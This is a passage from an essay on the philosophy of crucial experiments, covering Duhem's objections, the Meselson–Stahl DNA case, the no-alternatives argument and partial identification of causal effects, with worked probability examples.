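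They did rescue another theory in this way. Franz Neumann's hypothesis about the direction in which polarised light vibrates implied that a certain arrangement of beams would produce light and dark bands on a photographic plate. Otto Wiener tried this arrangement and saw no bands. Henri Poincaré then pointed out that Neumann could still be right if the brightness of light depends on the potential energy of the vibration and not, as everyone had assumed, on its kinetic energy.

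Premise 1 is doubtful because nobody can be sure the list is complete. In geometry, if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true. But light could be something other than Newton's projectiles or a vibration in a mechanical medium, and James Clerk Maxwell soon showed that it could be an electrical disturbance. In 1905, Albert Einstein proposed another possibility that Arago hadn't considered, that light carries its energy in discrete packets.

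Duhem also considers whether physicists could do without a list by deriving each hypothesis directly from observations. Newton claimed to have derived gravity from Kepler's laws, one of which is that each planet moves in an ellipse around the sun. But if Newton's theory is true, the planets also pull on each other, so their orbits aren't exact ellipses. Newton can't simply have generalised from Kepler's laws, because his theory contradicts them.

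The two objections correspond to conditions already on the list of five. An incomplete list of theories violates condition 1, and a false assumption about how the apparatus works violates condition 4. The objections are not equally serious. If the list of theories is incomplete, conclusion 5 fails. Conclusion 4 still holds because it doesn't depend on premise 1, so an experimenter who has missed the true theory can still be right to reject a false one.

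### Replies to Duhem

Weber accepts Duhem's logic but points out that it only rules out deductive certainty. An experiment can still give one hypothesis much better support than its rivals. Weber's example is the experiment by Matthew Meselson and Frank Stahl in 1957 on how DNA copies itself. They grew bacteria on heavy nitrogen until all their DNA was heavy, moved them to ordinary nitrogen, and measured the density of the DNA after each generation. There were three hypotheses:

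| How DNA copies itself | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy keeps one old strand | All intermediate | Half intermediate, half light |
| The old molecule stays whole | Half heavy, half light | A quarter heavy, three-quarters light |
| Pieces of the old molecule end up in every copy | All intermediate | All between intermediate and light |

The results matched the first row. But Meselson and Stahl had assumed they were measuring single DNA molecules. If each old molecule had stuck end to end to a new one, the second hypothesis could have produced the same results. They couldn't test this at the time. About five years later, Meselson's student Ron Rolfe broke the DNA into smaller pieces with sound waves and found that its density didn't change.

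Weber argues that the evidence was already strong in 1957, because the first hypothesis explained the results on its own, while the second needed an extra process that nobody had reason to expect. This seems right, and the extra process would also have had to be very precise, joining each old molecule to an equal length of new DNA every time. Still, Rolfe's experiment made the case much stronger, and it shows how scientists can test a doubtful assumption separately.

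Another reply uses probabilities. Suppose a physicist gives a theory a 60% chance of being true and an independent assumption about the apparatus 90%. Together they imply a result that doesn't occur, so at least one is false. If the failure is equally likely whether the theory, the assumption or both are false, the theory's probability falls to 13% and the assumption's only to 78%. The theory's falls further because the theory was more doubtful to begin with. A colleague who also gave the theory 60% but gave the assumption only 50% would end up giving the theory 43%. Weber objects that the verdict varies from person to person, but people can often settle such differences by finding out more about the apparatus. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) argues that every proposed solution relies on additional information of this kind.

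Neither reply shows that the list was complete. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush suggested that the list was complete in the DNA case, since a copy must contain all, some or none of an original strand. Weber answers that the cell might have broken down the old molecule entirely and built two new ones. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objects more generally that the best explanation on a list may only be the best of a bad lot. Weber replies that chemistry and biology had already ruled out most possibilities. For example, the copies had to preserve the order of the DNA's building blocks, so the old molecule had to serve as a template.

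That makes it much less likely that the true explanation was missing, but only if the background knowledge is correct. *Crucial Experiments* (2026) avoids the difficulty by defining a crucial experiment as one that confirms one of the rivals it tests and refutes the others. The experiment need not refute every possible rival.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned Duhem's doubt about lists into a historical argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). His target is *eliminative inference*, which means drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors (Konstantinou 2022, *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*). Stanford argues that scientists working on fundamental questions have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence and that later scientists adopted. He concludes that today's scientists are probably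 in the same position, so we should use their fundamental theories without believing them.

This argument is more worrying than the mere logical possibility of a rival, because it appeals to a record of actual failures. But *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that history doesn't provide evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in particular domains. On this view, people who believe current theories still face the challenge of giving evidence that such alternatives probably don't exist.

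### The no-alternatives argument

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger argue in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014) that a failed search for alternatives to a theory can be evidence for it. If scientists look hard for another theory and fail, there are probably few to find, and the fewer there are, the more likely their existing theory is to be right. Physicists use this kind of argument for string theory, which they can't yet test directly.

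The model has four variables:

- Y is the number of alternatives. An alternative must satisfy the accepted theoretical constraints, fit the existing data, and make different predictions about future experiments.
- D is the difficulty of the problem, given the scientists' abilities and tools.
- F is the event that scientists have searched and found no alternative.
- T is the claim that the theory is *empirically adequate*, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.

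Dawid and colleagues assume five conditions:

1. If we already know how many alternatives exist, the failed search gives no further information about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
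5. There are at least two possible numbers of alternatives for which the smaller makes both a failed search and the theory's adequacy strictly more likely.

They prove that a failed search then raises the probability of the theory. Write yᵢ for the probability of i alternatives and dⱼ for the probability of difficulty j. Let tᵢ be the probability that the theory is adequate if there are i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ the probability that the search fails if the difficulty is also j. Then

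P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ),

where the sum covers every difficulty j and every pair of numbers i < k. Conditions 3 and 4 ensure that neither difference is negative, and condition 5 makes at least one term positive. The left side is therefore positive, which means that F raises the probability of T. The result also holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we aren't certain that there are.

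For example, suppose there are either no alternatives or four, and the problem is either easy or hard, with equal probability in both cases.

| | No alternatives | Four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Theory is adequate | 90% | 20% |
| Search fails, easy problem | 100% | 10% |
| Search fails, hard problem | 100% | 90% |

Before the search, the theory has a probability of 55%. The search has a 75% chance of finding no alternatives. If it finds none, the probability that none exist rises from 50% to 67%, and the theory's probability rises to 0.67 × 90% + 0.33 × 20%, or 67%.

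The failure also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 63%, a slightly bigger increase than the theory's. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that this can weaken the argument. The failed search would raise the theory's probability to 84% if we knew that the problem was easy, but to only 57% if we knew that it was hard.

### Objections to the argument

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that condition 4 assumes what the argument is meant to prove. Someone who thinks that only observations can support a theory has no reason to accept that its probability depends on how many alternatives exist. Scientists don't pick theories at random, so five possible theories needn't each have a one-in-five chance.

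Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, the first five of which imply a background claim. When scientists rule out the first hypothesis, the background claim becomes less likely, and van Basshuysen argues that this should lower the probability of each of the other four hypotheses that imply it to slightly below 10%, even though fewer alternatives remain. But this counts the same evidence twice. Ruling out one hypothesis raises the probability of each of the others to one in nine. The background claim then has a probability of four in nine, which is already the total for the four remaining hypotheses that imply it, so no further adjustment is needed.

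The general objection is stronger than the counterexample. A thousand far-fetched alternatives needn't lower a theory's probability much. Condition 4 is most plausible when it covers only alternatives that scientists would take seriously, and people may disagree about which those are.

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects instead that the proof can't guarantee more than a negligible increase in the theory's probability. In the example, if we start with only a 1% chance that there are no alternatives and change nothing else, the failed search raises it from 20.7% to 21.4%. Someone who already agrees with Stanford will therefore learn very little from the search.

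In *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid (2021) replies that the starting probabilities needed for a significant increase are plausible in a successful field. Dawid and colleagues had suggested estimating these probabilities from past cases. If similar theories in the field have often made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to those theories, so there may be few now. Their best example is the Higgs particle. In a blog post, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger say physicists had been fairly sure it existed since the mid-1980s because no other model seemed to make particle physics consistent, and experimenters at CERN eventually found it.

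Stanford and Dawid therefore both argue from track records, but they disagree about which record to use. One success doesn't establish a success rate, and a fair count would have to include the theories that seemed to have no alternative and turned out to be wrong. Physicists were also confident only in the general mechanism behind the Higgs particle, not in any specific version of it, and a claim that covers many models is more likely to be right.

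### When a failed search is informative

A failed search is good evidence only if it would probably have found a rival had there been one. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival exists, and the search never reports one that isn't real:

| Chance that the search would find an existing rival | Chance that a rival exists after the search fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
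| 99% | 1% |

The first thing to check is how wide the search was. If a third of possible rivals involve a hidden common cause and a program considers only models without one, it has at most a two-thirds chance of finding a rival that exists. If there was a 50% chance of a rival before the search, there is still a 25% chance after even a perfect search of those models finds none.

It also matters how independent the searchers were. If three people each have a 50% chance of finding any rival that exists, and their chances are independent, a failure by all three reduces the probability that there is a rival from 50% to 11%. If they all use the same method and miss the same things, the probability falls only to 33%, as it would if one person had looked. Running one program with 50 random seeds, or asking one language model 50 times, is closer to the second case. So is surveying scientists who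 all learned the subject from the same textbooks.

The best way to test a search for rival explanations is to try it on cases where a rival is known to exist. If it finds the rival in 60 out of 60 such cases, we can be about 95% confident that it misses no more than one in twenty. But the test cases have to resemble the real one, and rivals that remain after researchers have removed all they could find are likely to be harder to find than the ones they removed.

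Two independent searches can also show roughly how many rivals both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 rivals, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second search found half of the first one's rivals, so its 15 are probably about half of all rivals, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the searches found 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. If both searches tend to find the same easy rivals, the estimate will be too low.

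A failed search for rival explanations only counts as evidence if people have really looked, so scientists who rely on one have a reason to fund work on alternatives. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, Dawid (2020) similarly replies to critics that taking this kind of evidence seriously favours pursuing rival research programmes rather than suppressing them.

### Reporting a range of answers

Researchers can answer a practical question without eliminating every rival explanation, by working out the range of answers that the remaining models allow. Economists call this *partial identification*.

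Suppose a survey covers 10,000 patients. Of the 6,000 who took a drug, 4,500 (75%) recovered, and of the 4,000 who didn't take it, 2,000 (50%) recovered. But hidden causes may have influenced both who took the drug and who recovered.

If everyone had taken the drug, the 4,500 would still have recovered. Nobody knows what would have happened to the 4,000 who didn't take it, so the recovery rate could be anything from 45% to 85%. If nobody had taken it, the rate could be anything from 20% to 80%. The drug's effect is therefore between 45 − 80 = −35 points and 85 − 20 = +65 points. Suppose a trial withholds the drug from a large random sample of the same kind of patients, and 35% recover. A second trial gives the drug to a random sample, and 55% recover.

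| Evidence | Recovery if everyone takes the drug | Recovery if nobody does | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 45% to 85% | 20% to 80% | −35 to +65 |
| Survey and trial without the drug | 45% to 85% | 35% | +10 to +50 |
| Survey and both trials | 55% | 35% | +20 |

If the drug is worth its cost whenever it raises recovery by at least five points, the doctors can stop after the first trial. Many causal models still fit, and they imply different effect sizes, but the drug is worth using under all of them. If the drug has to raise recovery by 15 points to be worth its cost, the doctors need the second trial. With small samples, they should also widen the range of possible effects to allow for chance.

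These ranges cover every pattern of hidden causes, so the doctors don't need to list the models. But the calculation assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's recovery. If the disease is contagious, the true effect may lie outside the range. Partial identification therefore still depends on condition 1, though it usually allows a much broader class of candidates.

Ranges from a search are less reliable. If researchers find two surviving models, with effects of +12 and +30 points, the full range is at least that wide, but a model they haven't found might give −5. They can stop safely only if they have a proof that no surviving model falls outside the range. Agreement among the models they have found is not enough, as the void certificates for bypass networks showed.

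### Rivals that no experiment could expose

Some rivals will survive every experiment that anyone can carry out, but on one view they don't matter. Dawid and colleagues treat theories as one theory if they make exactly the same predictions. This includes two versions of quantum mechanics that give very different accounts of what particles do. If such theories counted as separate, anybody could produce endless rivals by adding variables that have no observable effect. On this view, someone who knows what will happen in every possible experiment has nothing left to find out.

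The opposite view is that science should also explain why things happen, and that two theories can disagree about this while making the same predictions. If we can't tell which is true, we don't know a fact about the world, whether or not it is useful.

The claim that no experiment can detect an effect in a causal model depends on which experiments are counted. In Eberhardt's undetectable-arrow model, no hard intervention on the measured variables can reveal the direct effect of sleep on work, but people with certain homes and managers still benefit from it. The researcher never measured home or manager, but those people know about both and could use that information.

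A rival explanation that nobody can test today may also become testable later. Arago's original procedure for comparing the speeds of light in air and water didn't work until Foucault modified it, and Meselson and Stahl had to wait for Rolfe's test.

Situations that experimenters can't create may also arise on their own. The engineer may never get permission to switch off both cooling pumps, but both could still fail on the same night, and the two rules for the lamp would then give different predictions about whether anyone gets a warning. When rival models differ about something that could really happen, not knowing which is right has practical consequences, even if no experimenter could bring it about. The view that undetectable rivals don't matter is much more plausible for models that agree about everything that could happen, with or without an experimenter.
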